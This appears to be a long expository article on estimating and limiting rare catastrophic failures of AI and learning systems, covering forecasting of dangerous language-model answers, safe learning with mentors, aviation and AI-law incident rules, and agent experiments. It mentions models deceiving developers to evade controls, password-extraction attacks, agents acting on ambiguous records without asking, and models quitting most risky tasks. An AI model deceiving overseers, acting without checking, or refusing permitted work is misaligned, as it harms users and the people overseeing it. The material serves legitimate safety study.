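If a disaster has probability p per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance that n test episodes contain none is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn). A test of 100,000 episodes will therefore miss a one-in-a-million disaster about 90 per cent of the time. In 100 million uses, the same system will cause about 100 disasters.

The gap between testing and use is even larger for language models. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues note that a typical evaluation has hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues expect events nobody saw during development to become prominent in use.

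A clean test puts an upper limit on p. At 95 per cent confidence, the limit is the value of p that would produce a clean result only 5 per cent of the time. Setting e^(−pn) to 0.05 gives pn = ln 20, or about 3. By this *rule of three*, testers who see no failures in n episodes can rule out failure rates above 3/n at that confidence level.

| Clean test episodes | Highest rate not ruled out | Disasters that rate would cause in 100 million uses |
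|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 100 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

Testers need 3 million episodes without a failure to rule out failure rates above one in a million, or about 4.7 million episodes if one failure occurs. To show that a deployment will cause fewer than one disaster on average, they need three times as many episodes as the deployment itself, and a popular product can get that many only by being released.

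A system must also be much safer than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One with a rate of exactly one in a million gets through 3 million episodes without a disaster only 5 per cent of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, a system needs a rate of about one in 28 million.

### Evidence about a policy that has changed

The rule of three assumes that one policy produced all the episodes. Suppose a company releases 100 versions of a policy, and each runs for 30,000 episodes without a disaster. The 3 million episodes show that the average disaster rate across versions was below 1 in 1,000,000. But the newest version ran for only 30,000 of them, so its own rate could be as high as 1 in 10,000.

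A heavily used system can build up a record quickly enough to keep pace with frequent updates. Cursor's Tab model handles 400 million requests a day, or 3 million in about 11 minutes, so each version could in principle build up its own record before the next replaces it. Live users are exposed to any failures in the meantime, but this matters little when the worst outcome is a bad code suggestion. A hospital system that treats 100 patients a day would have to run for 82 years without an update to build up a record of 3 million cases.

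Old evidence keeps some value if designers strictly limit how far an update can change the policy. Suppose an update makes no action in any situation more than 1 per cent more likely than before, and the world stays the same. In an episode of 100 decisions, no sequence of events can become more than 1.01^100, or about 2.7, times as likely. An upper bound of one in a million on the chance of failure would rise to 2.7 in a million. After ten such updates the factor can reach about 21,000, so the old test is almost worthless.

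Ordinary training doesn't satisfy even this condition. It can make a very rare action, the kind that matters here, hundreds of times more likely while hardly changing the policy's usual behaviour.

### Forecasting failures that testing missed

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at the AI company Anthropic, tried to get more information from each test. A language model chooses its answers partly at random, so a query it refuses at first may produce a dangerous answer on the thousandth attempt. They call the chance of a dangerous answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Their method forecasts the highest elicitation probability among many future queries.

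1. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability p.
2. They convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. They take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that reach it.
4. They fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a high level falls almost linearly as the level rises. An invented example shows what this implies for p.

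| Rarity of query | Elicitation probability p | −ln p | Score ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | 13.8 | −2.63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | −1.93 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2% | 3.5 | −1.24 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1.7 | −0.55 |

Each row adds 0.69 to the score, which halves −ln p. A tester with 1,000 queries would see only the first two rows and might conclude that the model almost never gives a dangerous answer. The line predicts that the worst of 100,000 queries will get such an answer nearly one time in five.

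For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of any harmful answer. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent when 900 queries were used to forecast the highest value among 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high, because they can lead a developer to release the model.

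The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent figure, the remaining forecasts must have been off by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. The method is therefore better for warning of danger than for ruling it out.

In a harder experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly and counted any answer that contained a key piece of information. The method correctly predicted whether at least one query would have an elicitation probability above one half 75 per cent of the time. They also found that the overall danger can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 1 in 100,000, for example, the chance of at least one dangerous answer is 63 per cent.

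They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000 and always drew the test and deployment queries from the same source. Later work shows how much sharing a source matters. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* forecast the worst of a set of queries from others in the set, and reported a reliable match. But it used 30 per cent of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70 per cent, so it extrapolated by a factor of only 2.3. The set consisted of 25 paraphrases each of 309 queries, and a random split would have put versions of nearly every query on both sides.

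The method did worse on natural prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* applied it to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

One cause of such errors is a rare kind of input that the test misses. The same paper gives the example of a game in which users try to extract a password. Specially optimised attacks make up 0.32 per cent of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. The ten highest test scores then come only from ordinary attacks, and a line fitted to them cannot predict the scores of optimised ones.

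The paper's remedy is to train the model until the forecast is accurate. In the password game, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. An earlier version of the training, which had no safeguard against raising the risk, also made the forecasts more accurate but raised the highest chance of a leak from 0.11 to over 0.5. A developer who scored models only on how predictable their worst failure was could have chosen the riskier model.

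Other researchers search for the rare event itself. *Multilevel splitting* breaks it into stages, so a one-in-a-million event might become six stages, each with a one-in-ten probability. At each stage, the sampler discards the attempts that fail, copies the ones that pass and varies the copies. It then multiplies the six estimated probabilities to estimate the event's probability. With 1,000 samples per stage, this takes about 6,000 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would need a million on average to see the event once.

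*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied splitting to the internal activity of very small language models, for events with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for the right input text often found nothing and estimated zero. An older method based on internal activity tended to overestimate. Splitting did better overall when errors in both directions counted about equally, but the older method could do better when underestimates carried a much larger penalty. Penalizing underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate for a decision about releasing a dangerous system.

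*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to large models. Its sampler periodically shifts more of its sampling budget to half-written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare event, and it needs no extra training. All these methods measure one fixed model, but if the system keeps learning, a developer can repeat them after an update, which is rarely practical for a test with 3 million episodes.

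### Planning for the worst path

A designer can also build the worst case into the learner's own choices. Du and colleagues did this by letting τ in stepwise CVaR go to zero. Written for harm, the score of an action becomes

harm now + the highest score of any state that can follow.

This score does not depend on how likely a failure is, so a slide on the ramp counts in full whether it happens on one trip in ten or one in a billion. The learner therefore needs to know only which states can follow which. The MaxWP algorithm works as follows.

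1. It records every state that has ever followed each action.
2. It scores each action by the worst of those states.
3. It takes the action with the best score and updates the record.

The learner records only outcomes that have occurred, so it can only err by missing a bad outcome and rating an action too highly. If it does, it keeps taking the action until the bad outcome occurs, and the action's score then drops to its true value.

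Du and colleagues prove that the regret of MaxWP stays below a constant however many episodes it runs. Regret here compares the worst possible total reward under the learner's policy with the worst possible under the best policy. The constant is large when bad outcomes are rare, because it contains the number of steps per episode divided by the probability of the rarest next state. With ten steps and a one-in-a-million slide, the constant is at least 10 million. Regret can't exceed 10 per episode in their setting, so the bound gives no information for at least the first million episodes.

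By then the slide has probably happened, because the learner discovers that an action can end in disaster only when the disaster happens. MaxWP still responds much more strongly than UCB. One accident on the stairs moved only about 25 of the UCB robot's trips to other routes, while MaxWP would never take the stairs again as long as a route with a better worst case remained.

Du and colleagues found it difficult to say when such a learner may stop exploring and declare its policy the best, because a state that is very hard to reach looks the same as one that doesn't exist. The rule of three reflects the same difficulty, since a finite number of trials without a failure can lower the upper limit on the probability of failure but never bring it to zero.

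### When the safest choice is to do nothing

Suppose the designers give the robot a complete list of what can follow each action. Every route outside the depot has some chance, however small, of a fatal collision. Staying in the depot carries no such risk, so a robot that minimises the worst possible harm never leaves. If the designers then add to the list that its battery might catch fire and kill someone in the depot, every option has the same worst case and the score does not distinguish between them.

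*Minimax* choice over possible worlds is less extreme. The designers list several worlds that might be the real one, work out the expected result of each policy in each world, and choose the policy whose worst expected result is least bad. They weight chance events within each world by probability, but assign no probabilities to the worlds. In the table, each value is expected reward minus expected harm.

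| Policy | Value if pavement is clear | Value if there is hidden ice | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive normally | 10 | −50 | −50 | 50 |
| Drive slowly | 6 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Stay in the depot | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax again keeps the robot in the depot, even if hidden ice occurs only once in a century. In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing policies by their largest regret instead, where regret is the shortfall against the best policy for each world. Staying in has a regret of 10 if the pavement is clear, while driving slowly never has a regret above 4, so this rule sends the robot out slowly. But if driving slowly on ice were worth −20, its largest regret would be 20, and the rule would keep the robot in.

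Designers can also count the harm of inaction. If the robot carries medicine and a missed delivery causes a harm of 5, staying in is worth −5 in both worlds, and the best choice under ordinary minimax is to drive slowly. Another remedy is to exclude worlds that the data have made very unlikely, or to ignore events below some fixed probability. Each remedy requires a judgement about probability or value, which pure worst-case choice seemed to avoid.

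### Capping what one action can do

Engineers can limit the worst case themselves instead of relying on the learner to minimize it. They can put a speed governor on the delivery robot, a maximum dose on an insulin pump or a spending limit on a purchasing program. Halving the robot's top speed cuts the energy of a collision by three quarters, whatever the robot has learned. Unlike a shield, a cap restricts the action itself, so it doesn't require predicting where the action might lead.

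A cap also keeps working after updates, provided it sits outside the part that learns, so it is one of the few safety measures whose evidence remains valid for each new version. It lowers ρ, the largest loss from one decision, in Christiano's regret bound. Cutting ρ by a factor of 100 cuts the bound by the same factor, so caps can turn a dangerous setting into the low-stakes setting that the argument for regret requires.

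Small actions can still add up. A purchasing program limited to $100 per payment can lose $50,000 in a day if it makes 500 payments, so it needs a daily limit as well. Harm can also add up across copies of a system. If a company sends a faulty update to 10,000 robots, each may stay within its own limit while together they block every crossing in a city.

A cap can also cause harm that the capped quantity doesn't measure. For example, a robot held to walking pace may not clear a crossing before the lights change. Engineers therefore have to know in advance which quantity makes an action dangerous and how much of it a safe action may need. They know this for speed and insulin, but such a limit is much harder to set for a chatbot's advice.

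### Allowed rates in aviation

Aviation engineers set a maximum rate for each severity of harm. They rarely require the worst possible harm to be zero, because every aircraft can crash. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives these values for large aircraft.

| Failure class | Effect on people aboard | Allowed average rate per flight hour |
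|---|---|---|
| Minor | Discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

The rates are per flight hour, so they account for exposure. The maximum rate for each class above "minor" is a hundredth of that for the class below it.

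The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to the Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They concluded that such faults should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million flight hours. Later they assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 possible catastrophic faults and divided this limit equally among them, which allowed each fault one accident in a billion flight hours.

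Nobody can confirm such a rate by flying. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet that flies 3 million hours a year. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. If two independent control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. This calculation holds only if the channels fail independently, so the FAA asks for a separate analysis of shared causes such as fire, a maintenance mistake or a design error in both channels.

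Federal rules also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. Under the guidance, a very low estimated probability generally doesn't satisfy this requirement. Even a calculated rate of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

This standard would be hard to meet with a neural network that controls a vehicle by itself. Engineers have no table of failure rates for the network's parts, and one wrong output could be the single failure that causes a crash. The natural way to meet the standard would be to add an independent system that can catch the error, and designers would have to show that the two don't fail together. If the network kept learning, they would also have to keep producing paperwork, because the FAA expects at least an assessment of how each modification affects the existing safety analysis.

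### Serious incidents in AI law

AI laws have no comparable table of rates. In the European Commission's *Article 3*, the list of definitions in the EU's AI Act, "risk" combines the probability of harm with its severity. But the Act's reporting duty starts from a single event. A "serious incident", in the wording reproduced by Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

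- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The EU AI Act's *Article 73* normally gives providers of high-risk systems at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure or was a widespread breach of EU law. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), providers of the largest general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

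Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July postponed the obligations for many high-risk systems. The new date for stand-alone systems is 2 December 2027, according to CADE Project's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026). Many providers will therefore probably not have to report under Article 73 until then.

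SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A thousand separate incidents with one death each would not meet the threshold.

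The law's list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report within 15 days, is broader. It includes any loss of control that injures someone. It also includes cases without injury in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such a case would score zero on maximum harm. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

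California must publish a yearly summary of these incidents from 2027. Its reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model, but the law doesn't require it to cover how often people used the model. Without that number, readers of the summary can't tell whether a developer with five incidents runs a more dangerous model than a developer with one incident, or just a more popular model.

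Continual learning also makes incidents harder to investigate. Under Article 73, a provider investigating an incident must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A developer that updates its model every five hours produces about 70 new versions in 15 days. Unless it has saved the version that caused the harm, investigators may have only later versions to examine.

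## The chance of never causing a catastrophe

If even one catastrophe would be too many, designers need to score a system by its chance of getting through its whole deployment without causing one, since incident reports count disasters only after they happen. Most learning theory offers little help with this measure because it assumes that mistakes are recoverable.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose the delivery robot can leave its depot by either of two unmarked gates, and each locks behind it. One leads to the city, where the robot will earn a reward of 1 on every later step. The other leads to a walled yard, where it will never earn any reward. The robot can tell the gates apart only by going through one. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem.

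As with the two unfamiliar paths earlier, whatever odds the robot uses, in at least one of the two possible worlds it ends up in the yard with probability at least 1/2, so its expected regret over T steps is at least about T/2. Staying in the depot earns nothing in either world. Therefore, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, calls a state like the yard a *trap* and notes that algorithms designed for sublinear regret in general settings eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep exploring.

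Theorists usually rule the problem out by assumption, for example by assuming that each episode starts fresh or that the learner can always get from any state to any other. The episodic regret formula also hides the problem, because it measures regret from wherever the learner has ended up. Once the robot is in the yard, no policy earns any reward, so the robot has no further regret and counts as a success. Giving the learner a strictly safe policy also avoids the problem, but someone must already know one.

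### Multiplying the chances of survival

In Plaut's two papers, the learner instead relies on a *mentor*, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor or a driver who can take over a car. At each step the learner observes an input describing its situation and either acts or asks the mentor. If it asks, the mentor shows what they would do, and the learner does that.

In the 2024 model of Plaut and colleagues, each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe over all T steps is the product of these T probabilities, and regret compares two such products:

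Regret = product of the mentor's probabilities − product of the learner's probabilities.

If the mentor's actions would avoid catastrophe for the whole run with probability 0.99 and the learner's with probability 0.90, the regret is 0.09. The learner never observes these probabilities, since in the real world people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

The goal is *subconstant* regret, meaning that total regret goes to zero as the horizon T grows. Sublinear regret only requires the average regret per step to go to zero. The table shows how much this difference matters for three learners whose mentor never causes a catastrophe. Each learner's risk per step depends on T.

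| Horizon T | Chance of catastrophe if risk per step is 1/√T | If it is 1/T | If it is 1/T^1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.997% | 63% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 0.1% |

The average risk goes to zero in every column, but the first learner is still almost certain to cause a catastrophe, and the second is no safer at a million steps than at a hundred. Only the third has subconstant regret.

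Subconstant regret compares learners that designers have set up for different horizons, with more caution for the longer ones. A longer run can therefore be safer than a shorter one, although running any one learner for longer can't make it safer. To set the right level of caution, designers need to know the horizon T. When they don't, they usually restart the algorithm in blocks, each twice as long as the last. That works for sublinear regret, but not for subconstant regret, because the risk from the first short blocks stays in the total however many blocks follow. For a product with no planned end, designers can keep the total risk small by making the first block long, but they can't make it go to zero.

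### Why a few questions are not enough

Having a mentor isn't enough to solve the problem. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the number of questions an algorithm asks grows more slowly than T, its worst-case expected regret approaches 1, the largest possible value. In the problems they use to prove this, the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the learner almost certainly does.

1. The inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into f equal sections.
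2. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe. A separate coin flip for each section decides which.
3. The other action is harmless at the edges of the section. Its risk rises towards the middle, where it reaches L/(2f). The constant L limits how fast risk can change with the input.
4. An answer in one section tells the learner nothing about the others, so wherever it hasn't asked, it is wrong about half the time.

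The number of sections must be between the number of questions and the number of steps, T. If there were too few sections, the learner could ask once in each. If there were as many sections as steps, a learner could take the wrong action every time and still have at least about a 61 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe (for L = 1).

Suppose T is 1,000,000, L is 1, and the learner asks 1,000 questions in a world with 10,000 sections. It asks no questions in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times. A wrong action has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, but the risks add up to about 11, and the chance of never causing a catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

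### Asking when the situation is unfamiliar

A learner can do better if the mentor's behaviour is regular enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm combines a standard learner with a familiarity test.

1. It starts with a list of policies that the mentor might be following, all with equal weight.
2. At each step, with a small probability, it asks the mentor and reduces the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
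3. It then picks a policy, normally at random in proportion to the weights, and looks at the action this policy proposes.
4. Among its stored answers, it finds the most similar situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is further away than a fixed distance r, it asks the mentor, follows the answer and stores it.
5. If the stored situation is close enough, it takes the proposed action.

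Suppose the chosen policy proposes crossing the road in front of a parked bus. If the robot has stored a nearly identical scene in which the mentor crossed, it crosses. If the mentor has always waited in such scenes, the robot asks the mentor, no matter how many such scenes it has seen.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do, and the familiarity test limits the risk each time it does. Let n be the number of quantities that describe a situation. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the learner departs from the mentor's policy about T^(1/(2n+1)) times, and each departure adds a risk of at most r = T^(−2/(2n+1)). Multiplying the two gives the bound on regret, T^(−1/(2n+1)). The learner asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions.

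These rates assume what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*, which means that copying the mentor's action from a similar situation adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations. A 3 mm spot on an X-ray, for instance, should call for much the same action as a 3.1 mm spot. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that would be learnable if mistakes were harmless. One version of the theorem requires a limit on the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. Another version allows broader classes but requires that the inputs don't concentrate in too small a region.

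The result is also informative only if the mentor is very safe. A mentor with a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of avoiding one for a million steps, so even a learner certain to cause a catastrophe would have almost no regret. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

The guarantee improves very slowly with T unless situations are simple to describe.

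| Quantities n | Horizon T | Regret factor | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 0.27 | 52% |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.93 | 97% |

With ten quantities, the regret factor falls to 0.01 only after 10^42 steps. The full bound also contains log T, which is about 14 at a million steps, so the bound would be above 1 at that point unless L is small. The rates are slow because the learner needs a stored answer near every situation it may meet, and the number of small regions needed to cover a space grows exponentially with n. A camera image consists of thousands of numbers, so the method would need a much shorter description of what the camera sees.

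### Earning reward as well

A learner can avoid catastrophe without doing anything useful. The 2025 paper extends the guarantee to learners that must also earn reward, in decision processes where the learner can't leave some states. The mentor and the learner now start from the same state and follow their own paths, so a robot in the yard is compared with a mentor in the city, and its regret is T − 1.

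Plaut and colleagues prove the result using three *reductions*, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to the next.

1. They begin with a standard algorithm that sees the correct action after every step. They let it see the answer only on about k randomly chosen steps, and its number of mistakes over T steps is then at most T/k times its bound for k steps.
2. They add the familiarity test. This turns any algorithm that does well when mistakes are harmless into one that avoids catastrophe.
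3. They leave the algorithm unchanged and prove that its total shortfall in reward is at most T + 1 times its regret for catastrophe, with that regret now measured as a sum instead of a product.

The last step works because one wrong turn can lose at most the reward of all the remaining steps, which is at most T. If the total amount of irreversible damage goes to zero, T times that amount grows more slowly than T. The proof treats separately the loss from being in worse places than the mentor and the loss from acting worse once there.

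Both the shortfall in reward and the number of questions are of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For ten quantities and a million steps, this is about 534,000, so the share of steps on which the learner asks a question falls from 72 to 53 per cent. The regret factor for catastrophe is almost the same, at 0.53 instead of 0.52. Plaut and colleagues call such bounds barely sublinear and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect a set of mentor decisions collected before deployment could improve the bounds considerably, because the learner wouldn't have to cover the whole space with its own questions.

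### Starting from beliefs about the world

Kosoy's learner does not need a measure of similarity. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses and then works in intervals. Each hypothesis describes how the world and the mentor, here called the advisor, behave. The advisor must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action in every state.

1. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and plans the best policy for it.
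2. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor takes only safe actions.
3. If the action fails the check, the learner *delegates*, which means that the advisor acts in its place.
4. It updates its beliefs and discards hypotheses that have become very improbable.

This learner can end up much better than its advisor. An advisor who chooses among safe actions almost at random is good enough, since the learner uses the advisor to find out what is safe and its own planning to find out what is best. Kosoy proves that regret against the best possible policy grows as the horizon to the power 3/4, and the number of delegations as the horizon to the power 1/4. At a horizon of a million these are about 32,000 and 32, far below the figures for Plaut's algorithm. (Kosoy discounts future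 rewards, so "horizon" here means roughly how far ahead the learner plans.)

The difference comes from assuming a short list of hypotheses. Both bounds are also multiplied by the number of hypotheses to the power 1.5. With ten hypotheses, this factor raises the regret bound to a million, which is the most the learner could lose. With 100, the bound gives no information unless the horizon exceeds a trillion.

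Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow an infinite list of possible worlds. Their learner ranks the worlds by the probability it assigns them and takes them from the top until their total probability reaches a fraction β, such as 95 per cent. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those worlds. To decide whether to defer to the mentor, it samples a world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs and estimates the reward from following the mentor. It defers if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

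In the long run, this learner earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. Their proof uses an imaginary twin of the real world.

1. Take any event, such as the robot driving into a canal. The twin is identical to the real world until the event happens, and from then on its reward is zero for ever.
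2. As long as the event hasn't happened, no observation can distinguish the two, so the twin keeps a fixed share of the probability that the learner gives to the real world.
3. If β is close enough to 1, the twin is among the worlds the learner considers, and in the twin the event is worth nothing.
4. The learner therefore chooses something else, or defers if every option is worth nothing.

The designers don't need to define or recognise the event, but the learner's world-models must be able to compute it. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β) divided by the twin's prior probability. If that prior was 1 in 100,000, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1 per cent requires a β of at least 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the real world and its twins gain probability before the learner takes over. Their results on reward and deferral hold only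 in the limit, with no rate of convergence, and the computation is intractable for all but very simple lists of world-models.

These guarantees disappear if the list of hypotheses omits the real world. Cohen and Hutter's bound divides by the real world's prior probability, which is then zero. In practice, the learner may be confidently wrong. Suppose that in every hypothesis on Kosoy's list, the advisor's route depends only on location. The robot sees the advisor drive across a frozen canal in January, concludes that crossing there is safe, and crosses in March, when the ice may be too thin. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by including every world that a computer program could simulate, but that makes their algorithm impossible to run.

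Plaut's algorithm needs no prior over worlds, but it needs a class of policies that contains the mentor's and a measure of distance between situations that includes temperature. Without temperature, the algorithm would treat the canal in January and the canal in March as the same situation. The designer can therefore still leave out something important, but in the description of the input rather than in the list of worlds.

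### Mentors and measures of similarity can be wrong

Regret against a mentor doesn't include the mentor's failures. If each of the 534,000 answers in the earlier example has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, the mentor has about a 41 per cent chance of causing at least one, and none of this counts as regret. Bad advice can also damage what a system learns. *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a learner that mastered a simple version of the video game Kangaroo without advice but did much worse after its designers gave it the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". Advice worked better in a block-stacking task, where the learner asked an expert about the situations that gave it trouble.

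Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor watching a system may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never carry one out. It is therefore safer for the system to ask the mentor "what would you do here?" than "may I do this?", which is what most software agents ask.

Answering requests for help also tires people. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, note that frequent requests increase an operator's workload, while late ones can lead to irreversible failures. They train a robot to ask when past experience suggests that help will be useful. A robot that asked in half of all steps would in effect need a full-time operator.

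A system can't base its decision to ask a question on a difference it can't observe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for software agents in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. Suppose a user wants to cancel Sophia Silva's booking, and everything the agent is allowed to look up is the same whether there is one booking under that name or two. Any agent is then equally likely to cancel before asking its first question in both cases. Telling the agent to be careful makes it more cautious by the same amount in both.

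They tested this with 16 kinds of request. When a search listed both matching records, 36 earlier agents acted without asking in 20 per cent of runs on average. This rose to 54 per cent when the search showed one record but reported that two existed, and to 79 per cent when it gave no sign of the second. Three of the newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5, never acted without asking in the first two cases, but did so in at least 93 per cent of runs in the third. These models acted in 3 to 14 per cent of runs when a note beside the result warned that other records might match, and in 38 to 81 per cent when only the tool's description mentioned the limit. Changing the tool helped more. In a simulated shop where two customers shared a name and postcode, earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations when the lookup returned the wrong customer first. When the lookup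 also checked the street, they completed nearly as many tasks as with a single customer.

### Experiments on learning when to ask

Plaut's theorem assumes that the system can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. In most experiments on asking for help, the system has to judge this for itself. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) used CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, so the agent learned to run right. In the test the coin could be anywhere, and the agent often jumped over it. The agent could ask a second agent, trained on the test levels, what to do.

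Asking helped even when the agent rarely did it. But methods that asked when the agent was unsure of its next action mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better than these methods, and about as well as a detector of unusual images, because some of the random questions came before the mistake. If the mistake had been fatal, questions at the wall would have come too late to help.

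Trinh and colleagues then trained two deciders directly on the test levels to see how well asking could work. The one given the screen asked in 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal representation asked more often without the coin (13.4 per cent) than with it (6.1 per cent). The agent had apparently not learned to represent the coin, since it never needed to. Any test based on that representation would therefore rate two scenes that differ only in the coin as equally familiar.

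*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 simulated environments. No method was best in more than three, and asking the expert at random, at a frequency tuned in advance, was again among the strongest. In ten environments, a decider trained on the test conditions did much better than any of the methods. The experts in both studies were programs that always answered immediately, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods would work with tired or distracted people.

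Language models can follow an instruction to stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, such as bank accounts and door locks. Telling the models they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information raised it by 0.40, and helpfulness fell by only 0.03.

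| Model | Safety before | Safety with strict instruction | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 58% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0% |

The small loss of helpfulness should be interpreted cautiously. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned almost three quarters of its tasks, yet its helpfulness score barely moved from about 1.0 out of 3. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that the models mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. Another language model assigned all the scores, and it may also have scored well-explained refusals too highly. GPT-5 gained less, but it refused far less often and had a much higher helpfulness score of 1.91.

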